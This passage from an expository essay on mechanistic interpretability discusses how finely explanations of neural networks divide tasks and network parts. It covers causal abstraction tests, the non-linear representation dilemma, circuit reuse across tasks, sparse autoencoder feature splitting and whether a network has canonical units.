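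Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a task with a much larger tree of steps. A network had to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were full of words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known algorithm solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. The researchers searched each network for one phrase comparison at a time, treating it as the only intermediate variable. A BERT-based network that got 88% of the test examples right matched part of the tree, while an older type of network that got 46% right did not. We would expect this if the tree helps explain the BERT-based network's success, although two networks are too few to establish it.

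### A coarse model can hold where a finer one fails

We can now make the depth of an explanation exact by nesting causal models. Suppose x, y and z are single digits, and consider three models of the same network:

1. The answer is x + y + z, with no intermediate variable.
2. The network computes P = x + y, and the answer is P + z.
3. The network computes the tens digit K and the units digit U of x + y, and the answer is 10K + U + z.

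The third model divides the sum P from the second into two parts. To test them, we again run the network on (1, 2, 3) but take values from a run on (4, 8, 7), where x + y is 12:

| Model | Value swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate variable | None | 6 |
| One | P changes from 3 to 12 | 15 |
| Two | K changes from 0 to 1 | 16 |
| Two | U changes from 3 to 2 | 5 |
| Two | K and U both change | 15 |

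Any network that adds correctly satisfies the first model. The second is riskier, because it requires a value we can swap. The third requires two values we can swap independently.

Swapping K and U together is the same as swapping P, so if the third model is correct, the second must be too, with P located wherever K and U are. But the second can be correct when the third is wrong, because a network might represent 12 as a single quantity, like a position on a ruler, with nothing that corresponds to the tens digit. So when a broad explanation fails, that counts against every more detailed version of it, but the failure of a detailed version is no evidence against the broad one.

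In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes, then tested each of its 12 layers for the seven values in the first table.

The network might spread a value such as x + y over many neurons, so distributed alignment search looks for directions in the activations instead of individual neurons. It swaps the activations along a set of directions between inputs, and adjusts the directions until the network's answers match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. The fraction of swaps that produce a match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

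Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could swap x, y and z separately, so the network hadn't yet added them. At layer 11, they could swap only the total. Between those layers, the models for x + y and for z fit best, but neither was completely accurate. The preference for x + y probably comes from the order of the text, since GPT-2 can use x but not z when it processes y.

The model whose intermediate variable is the total was perfectly accurate at every layer, even the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. This is because swapping everything that affects the answer always produces the other input's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial, since it reveals no more about the network's steps than a model with no intermediate variable. High accuracy therefore means little until we know how much the model could have got wrong.

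### Sums with and without a carry

Granularity can change while depth stays the same. For example, adding two two-digit numbers can be divided once, into adding the units and adding the tens. A coarse hierarchy treats adding the units as one subtask. A finer one separates the sums that need a carry, which are 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, from those that don't.

Suppose researchers study only sums without a carry, such as 23 + 14 = 37. A model that adds each column separately predicts every answer correctly. But for 27 + 15, it would give 32 instead of 42, because it drops the carried 1.

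Swaps between sums without a carry wouldn't reveal the missing step. If part of the network represents the carry, its value is 0 on all of these sums, so swapping it changes nothing. A swap between a sum with a carry and one without would be more informative. If we run the network on 23 + 14 but replace only the carry with its value from 27 + 15, the answer should change from 37 to 47.

An explanation can treat the carry either as an extra step or as a boundary between two kinds of sum. Both descriptions fit the same correct answers, but they imply different mechanisms in the network. If the carry is a step, there should be a value that researchers can swap from one kind of sum to the other, but there may be no such value if the network uses two separate circuits. A hierarchy that separates the two kinds of sum doesn't show which description is right.

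### Different models for different inputs

Granularity also matters when a model is only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues ask what it would mean if 70% of swaps gave the predicted result. The model might be mostly right about how the network works, or completely misleading. The network might also work in different ways on different inputs, with the model describing only one of them.

To allow for this, they combine several causal models and assign each one its own group of inputs. For example, a combined model might propose that the network adds x and y first when x is at most 3, adds y and z first when x is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when x is larger. They find the groups in four steps:

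1. For every pair of inputs, swap the proposed value in both directions and record whether each answer matches the prediction.
2. For each model, look for a large group of inputs whose swaps with one another reach a chosen accuracy.
3. Assign the largest group to its model, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Leave any inputs that no model can explain to the trivial model.

The strength of an explanation is the fraction of inputs that the trivial model doesn't have to cover. Requiring higher accuracy usually reduces strength, because fewer inputs meet the standard.

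In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the required accuracy was 90% or higher. At 80% there was no difference. The results were similar in layer 10 of a network trained on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". These expressions have two natural solutions. One is to work from the inside out, and the other is to apply the outer "not" to each part first, which turns the example into "X or not Y". A combination of two models, one of which used a value from the second solution, covered 88% of the 64 inputs with perfect accuracy, while neither model alone covered half.

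These figures make the combined models look somewhat better than they are, because the method forms its groups from the inputs on which swaps worked and scores only swaps within a group. It also produces a list of inputs without explaining why the network would treat them differently. Researchers could look for a rule that describes each group, such as whether x + y needs a carry, and test it on swaps that weren't used to form the groups. If the rule held, they would have found a boundary between tasks from the network's behaviour under intervention, without choosing it in advance.

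### One division across many tasks

Variengien and Winsor (2023) ran the broadest test of a shallow division in *Look Before You Leap*. They studied tasks in which a model reads a passage and then has to retrieve something from it, such as a character's name or the city where a story is set. They proposed that models do this in two steps at the last token, with the middle layers identifying the request and the later layers finding the answer in the passage.

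To test whether a model's activations carry only the request or an answer it has already retrieved, researchers took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a middle layer while the model processed another prompt. Suppose the first prompt asks for a character's name, and the second contains a different story and asks for the city. If the inserted activations carry only the request, the model should name the character in the second story. An answer from the first story would mean that the model had already retrieved it.

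The tests covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of the 106 model-task combinations, the division preserved at least 70% of the correct answer's original probability. These models are now old, but the result is still a good example of how widely a simple division can apply.

The two steps also fit the coloured objects circuit, in which some heads direct others towards the right colour. But the two-step division does not specify how a model finds the answer. Entity binding also involves retrieval, and the circuits described earlier suggest that a model may use different mechanisms for different list positions. This still fits the division, because a model could work out the request in one way and then find the answer in several. Researchers can ignore these differences unless they want more than the broad explanation, for example to predict errors at particular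 list positions.

### Several steps on one prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) uses a much finer granularity. One of its examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state and then recall its capital.

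The researchers traced influences between learned features, which are patterns in the model's activations that often have a recognisable meaning. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that promote the names of capitals, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as swapping P in the addition network, and here the intermediate value is the state.

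They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is incomplete even for this prompt. Each trace describes only one prompt. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are not representative.

At their simplest, the retrieval and Dallas explanations each have one intermediate value, the request in the first and the state in the second. They are therefore similar in depth and differ mainly in the range of inputs they cover. To turn the Dallas example into an explanation of a task, researchers would have to test the same swap on many cities and states, including ones where the direct association is weak.

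### Whether any algorithm can be made to fit

All these tests depend on how researchers match variables to the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. This goes further than the earlier finding that small networks can have many explanations.

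The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input, that some pattern of activations in each layer can produce each possible answer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Suppose we want to show that our addition network computes x + z, even though it computes x + y. We need a swap from (4, 6, 8) to (1, 2, 3) to give 14. The activations contain everything about both inputs, and some pattern of activations makes the network answer 14, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can send the swapped values to that pattern. It can do the same for every other pair of inputs, but then much of the calculation happens in the mapping.

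Sutter and colleagues tested this on IOI, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complicated mapping, they matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, but one mapping was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. Linear mappings instead became more accurate roughly in line with the model's performance.

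One response is to allow only linear mappings, as distributed alignment search does. This limits how much of the computation the mapping itself can perform. But some networks seem to represent information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant values linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

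Linear mappings can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses between "is" and "are" from the grammatical number of the subject. The model also represents the subject's gender, but doesn't use it to choose the verb. Suppose it represents singular as −1 and plural as 1 along one direction, and "man" as −3 and "woman" as 3 along another. A mapping can treat the diagonal between these directions as a single variable.

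Suppose we replace this variable in "The man next to the counter" with its value from "The woman next to the counter". The two phrases' gender values differ by 6, and their number values are the same. A swap along the diagonal changes each value by 3, half the total difference. The number value therefore rises from −1 to 2, and the model continues with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although it normally has no effect on it.

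Checking the model's ordinary behaviour would expose the false algorithm in this example, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The check wouldn't help if the false algorithm gave the same answers as the model. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found spurious variables in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, even with mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, so limiting the mapping is not enough.

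Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can fit to it, because each mapping gives a way to control the network's answers. But they argue that an algorithm explains the network well only if it also helps us predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. A complicated mapping built around known inputs gives us little reason to expect the algorithm to help with those predictions.

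Their example is a task that asks whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. The answer is "yes" for a pair of identical shapes and a pair of identical faces. If a child solves this by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows that point up or down. Even a perfectly accurate list of the child's past answers would not support that prediction.

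The results for IOI give this reply some support. Sutter and colleagues found that the complicated mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, but had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Whether a mapping generalises therefore depends on how different the new inputs are. Testing on more sentences of the same kind would be too easy, while requiring an explanation of IOI to work on arithmetic would be too strict.

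In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a stricter definition that could also help. Ordinary causal abstraction compares the results of interventions. Their version also requires each rule in the algorithm to match a particular arrangement of the network's components. In the addition example, we would have to show that swapping P has the right effect and also identify the components that compute P from x and y. They leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction would meet this standard.

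A task hierarchy could make the requirement to generalise more precise. Researchers could learn a mapping on one set of IOI sentences, then test it without further training on new names, new templates and eventually neighbouring tasks. Where the mapping stopped working would show how coarse a task the explanation covers. Unlike premise 4, this use doesn't require the hierarchy to be ground truth. A poor choice of neighbours would make the test less informative, but it wouldn't make a correct explanation false.

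## Which parts of the network a task is matched to

Depth and granularity concern how finely we divide the task. An explanation also has to name parts of the network, and the task hierarchy doesn't determine how large those parts should be. For example, Wang and colleagues matched one step of indirect object identification (IOI), finding the repeated name, to a few attention heads. Someone else could match the same step to the whole layers containing those heads, or to particular directions in the activations, without changing the hierarchy.

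A poor choice of network parts makes the explanation too general or too specific. Suppose we want to know how a model adds two-digit numbers. If the MLP block in its fifth layer is essential for addition, but also for answering science questions, naming that block explains little about addition. If we instead find 500 neurons that matter for 47 + 63, but most of them don't matter for 21 + 35, we have explained only how the model adds 47 and 63.

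### Circuits of blocks and circuits of neurons

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both problems in five language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. They ran each experiment at two unit sizes, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 units per model) and once with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

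For each task, they scored every part on each of 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these example circuits. Their measure of consistency is

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over all examples

where Cᵢ is the circuit for example i and S is the circuit for the task. If an example's circuit has 24 parts and 18 of them are also in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 75%.

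To measure specificity, they ablated whole circuits by setting their parts to zero:

gap(A) = drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

A gap near 0 means that performance on task A drops about as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. Two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), scored the parts. Both use gradients, but RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the layers so that the total credit stays constant.

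| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of neurons are therefore specific to a task but vary between its examples, unlike circuits of heads and blocks, which are consistent but hardly specific. Even 4% reuse is well above chance, because a neuron with a random 10% chance of being in each example's circuit would almost never appear in half of them. So each task has a small set of recurring neurons that matter to it in particular, but most of the neurons in any one example's circuit are outside that set. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros produced the same contrast between neurons and the larger components.

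The gaps for heads and blocks are small partly because the circuits were nearly the same across tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 parts. EAP-IG filled 93.5% of those places with MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks, so each circuit included nearly all of them. The circuits for IOI and logic were identical. Removing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, in which case the test had little chance of finding a difference.

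RelP selected more heads, but its circuits mattered less to accuracy. Ablating one lowered accuracy, on average, by only 11% of the model's normal accuracy more than ablating random parts did. The average gap of 5.4 points also comes mostly from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1 and 1. Li and Subramani ablated whole parts, so an edge-level test might still find differences between the tasks.

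The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. An EAP-IG circuit for addition would therefore probably have more in common with an EAP-IG circuit for IOI than with a RelP circuit for addition. A tree built from such overlaps could reflect the method's tendency to select MLP blocks as much as similarity between tasks.

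Li and Subramani found that all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, half of those in the model, and three attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI. This head might be doing the same job each time, but so many tasks involve reading the important words that finding this step in two of them is weak evidence that they are closely related. The same doubt applies to the 25 heads that Merullo and colleagues found in both IOI and the coloured objects task, although they described more specifically what the shared heads do.

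Addition was an exception. When the researchers ablated only the heads and blocks in addition's circuit but not in another task's, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the parts exclusive to a task's circuit hurt other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. Heads and blocks may therefore be small enough to isolate addition but not the other tasks, so even tasks at the same level of a hierarchy may need units of different sizes.

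### Learned features

Both of these unit sizes come from the network's architecture, which may not match how the network represents information. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations. The directions overlap slightly, but this causes little confusion as long as few concepts are active at once. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts, and the direction for a single concept would be a better unit.

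Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to look for these directions. An autoencoder is a small network that turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ come from training, which minimises

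‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers also choose the number of features, called the dictionary size.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using dictionaries of about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers:

| Parts | Reuse | Average gap (share of normal accuracy) |
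|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features were as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Using features also made the circuits about ten times smaller. But the dictionaries left between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The researchers held this remainder fixed during ablation, so it may have preserved some of what a task needs.

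IOI shows how an explanation in terms of features can become too specific. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features in the task's circuit, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each sentence's own top 10% of features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. The second test removed at least four times as many features, so some extra damage is unsurprising, but it is still striking that the first test didn't reduce accuracy at all. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the right name differ from one sentence to the next.

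If features in this model are specific to particular names, they suit a finer task than IOI, such as IOI with the name "Mary". An account of IOI as a whole would have to describe a role that different features fill in different sentences. A single name mover head can copy "Mary" in one sentence and "Tom" in another, so attention heads match the general task better, even though many also serve other tasks.

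### Features that split and combine

Dictionary size also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and it resembles moving from a category to its subcategories. We might hope to match each level of a task hierarchy to a dictionary size, with small dictionaries for broad tasks and large ones for narrow tasks.

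In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that this would work. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their experiments test whether dictionaries are complete and atomic.

To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked that information, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, the information was already there and is now counted twice. Features without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest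 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". A larger dictionary therefore adds new features as well as dividing old ones.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and would use only one. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" gives no information beyond "blue" and "square".

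To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, describing each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein was split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts and asked to pick the feature from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature is related to these simpler features but may not be just a combination of them.

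The relations between features in small and large dictionaries don't form a tree. Some features have two parents, as "blue square" does with "blue" and "square", and others, like "make sure", have none. Increasing the dictionary size therefore isn't the same as moving down a hierarchy of tasks. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever works best for the purpose. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

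The features a dictionary contains also depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. A researcher using a dictionary trained on general text could wrongly conclude that the model has no separate representation of refusal.

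### Choosing parts by description length

Sharkey and colleagues suggest that description length might be a better target than sparsity. The best parts would then be those that give the shortest complete description, counting both the list of parts and the information needed to specify which parts the network uses on each input.

This can reverse the choice in the example of colours and shapes. If all nine combinations are equally common, specifying one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and specifying its colour and shape separately takes the same number (log₂ 3 + log₂ 3). But the list of six separate features is shorter than the list of nine combinations, so description length favours separate colours and shapes. If every square were blue, every circle red and every triangle green, three combined features would give the shortest description. The best parts therefore depend on which combinations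 occur in the data, as well as on what the network can represent.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to the network's weights and tests the method on three toy models. Features describe the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, but the weights are what carry out the computation. The method divides the full list of weights, θ, into components of the same length that add up to it:

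θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

As few components as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. These aims pull in opposite directions. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and ten unrelated skills, each of which uses its own 100 weights, and every input requires one skill. We could describe the computation on an input in three ways:

- With the whole network as one component, there is nothing to choose, but we have to describe all 1,000 weights.
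- With one component per weight, each component is very simple, but we have to name 100 of them at about 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits in total.
- With one component per skill, we name one of ten, which takes about 3.3 bits, and describe its 100 weights.

The last description is the shortest, and its parts match the tasks. The unit size followed from which weights the network uses together, so nobody had to choose it in advance. In a real network, the method would be unlikely to separate two skills that always occurred together.

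Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided each weight matrix W into very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. The model used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position in the text. In the attention layers, pieces typically spanned several heads. For instance, two pieces in the second layer together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". If language models often spread a step across heads in this way, a circuit made of whole heads would also include each head's other computations, which could be one reason such circuits aren't specific.

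The method also requires that the unnecessary components can be removed in any combination, which should prevent feature splitting. Suppose three near-copies replaced a single base64 component, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Three full-strength copies would add up to three times the original weights, so a fourth component would have to cancel the excess. On a letter, removing the fourth component and the two unneeded copies together would do no harm. But removing only the fourth would leave the effect three times as strong as the original, so this split doesn't meet the requirement.

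During training, the method automatically searches for the most damaging combinations and adjusts the pieces to withstand them. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept just the necessary pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The pieces withstood 20 steps of this search reasonably well, but after 160 steps the model's predictions were completely different. Complete robustness may not be desirable, but this result makes it hard to treat the pieces as the network's actual mechanisms.

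The method still requires the researcher to decide how to weigh the five terms in its training objective against one another. With a different balance, it could divide the same network weights into larger or smaller pieces. One term penalises pieces that are necessary on many inputs, because some pieces had combined two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that this is the best way to encourage simplicity.

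### Whether one decomposition is right

The failure to find canonical units might mean that the methods aren't good enough yet, or that no unique set of units exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have assumed too quickly that there is a "One True Decomposition". Feature splitting looks like a failure only under that assumption. Without it, a dictionary with one base64 feature and a dictionary with three might both be good descriptions.

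Their main comparison is with biology, where scientists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one of these as the only true parts of life. Williams and colleagues also defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it in different ways for different purposes. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, make predictions and intervene. Someone who wants to disable addition with little harm to other skills might prefer neurons, while someone who wants to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar names in IOI might prefer heads.

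Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, take a similar view of parts. They count any structure that serves a function as a component, including circuits and patterns spread over many neurons, and hold that what is relevant depends partly on what the investigator wants to know. But they also want explanations of how a whole system is organised, because explanations made for one context may not predict the system's behaviour in another. This limits how much the choice of parts can vary with the purpose, because the separate accounts eventually have to fit together.

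The case for natural divisions starts from generalisation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network can work on inputs it has never seen only if it has learned regularities in its training data. In their view, these regularities leave structure inside the network that amounts to an explanation of its behaviour. They call this the network's "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

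Requiring an explanation to match intermediate values as well as outputs is stricter than the usual measure of faithfulness, which compares only outputs. If we explained Cummins's repeated-addition machine by the school method of multiplication, we would predict every product correctly but get the intermediate values wrong. Researchers can therefore be right or wrong about the intermediate values, whatever their purpose.

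However, matching the activations doesn't tell us how to divide them. The dictionaries with six and nine features could both reconstruct the activations for a blue square perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that good explanations compress what they explain, which might favour one dictionary over the other. But the shortest description depends on which inputs we include and how we measure simplicity, so compression gives a unique answer only once we have settled both.

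A pluralist can accept that there is only one set of activations and that an explanation must not contradict it, and someone who believes in natural divisions can accept that an account of heads and an account of the computations inside them are both true. The two sides disagree when two decompositions cut across each other, such as one into whole heads and one into pieces that span several heads. A pluralist can keep both if both are useful, while someone who believes in natural divisions would consider at least one of them only a convenient approximation. Bushnaq and colleagues leave this open. They call components that meet all their conditions strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

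### A hierarchy without agreed parts

If the pluralists are right, a claim that two tasks share much of their computation is incomplete until it specifies the kind of part being compared, such as blocks, heads or neurons. Addition and the science questions share most of their blocks but almost none of their neurons, so they can be close in one hierarchy and far apart in another. Each hierarchy can be accurate for its own unit size, so when a circuit of neurons conflicts with a hierarchy based on heads, both may be right. Premise 4, however, requires a single hierarchy that every correct explanation must be consistent with.

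Premise 4 is more plausible if the network has natural divisions. There would then be a fact about which of its real parts two tasks share, and a hierarchy based on those parts could show that a circuit is wrong. But before building the hierarchy, researchers would have to identify the parts, or have good evidence that a measure that is easier to compute, such as gradient similarity, reflects which parts the tasks share. The 2024 post proposes the reverse order, using the hierarchy to help find the mechanisms.

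Researchers could instead use the hierarchy to choose the parts of the network, by looking for units that related tasks share and unrelated tasks don't. In the tests by Li and Subramani, neurons fit this pattern best. The two sets of science questions shared many neurons, with Jaccard indices of 0.35 to 0.56, and no other pair of tasks scored above 0.19. But these two sets come from the same benchmark and have the same format, so finding overlap between them isn't a demanding test.

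If researchers chose units because they agreed with a hierarchy, it would also be circular to use that agreement as evidence for the hierarchy. To avoid this, they could choose the units using one group of tasks and then use them to predict the overlaps in another. They could also test both the units and the task distances on networks trained on known programs. If the units recovered the operations the programs share, researchers would have some reason to trust them in a language model.
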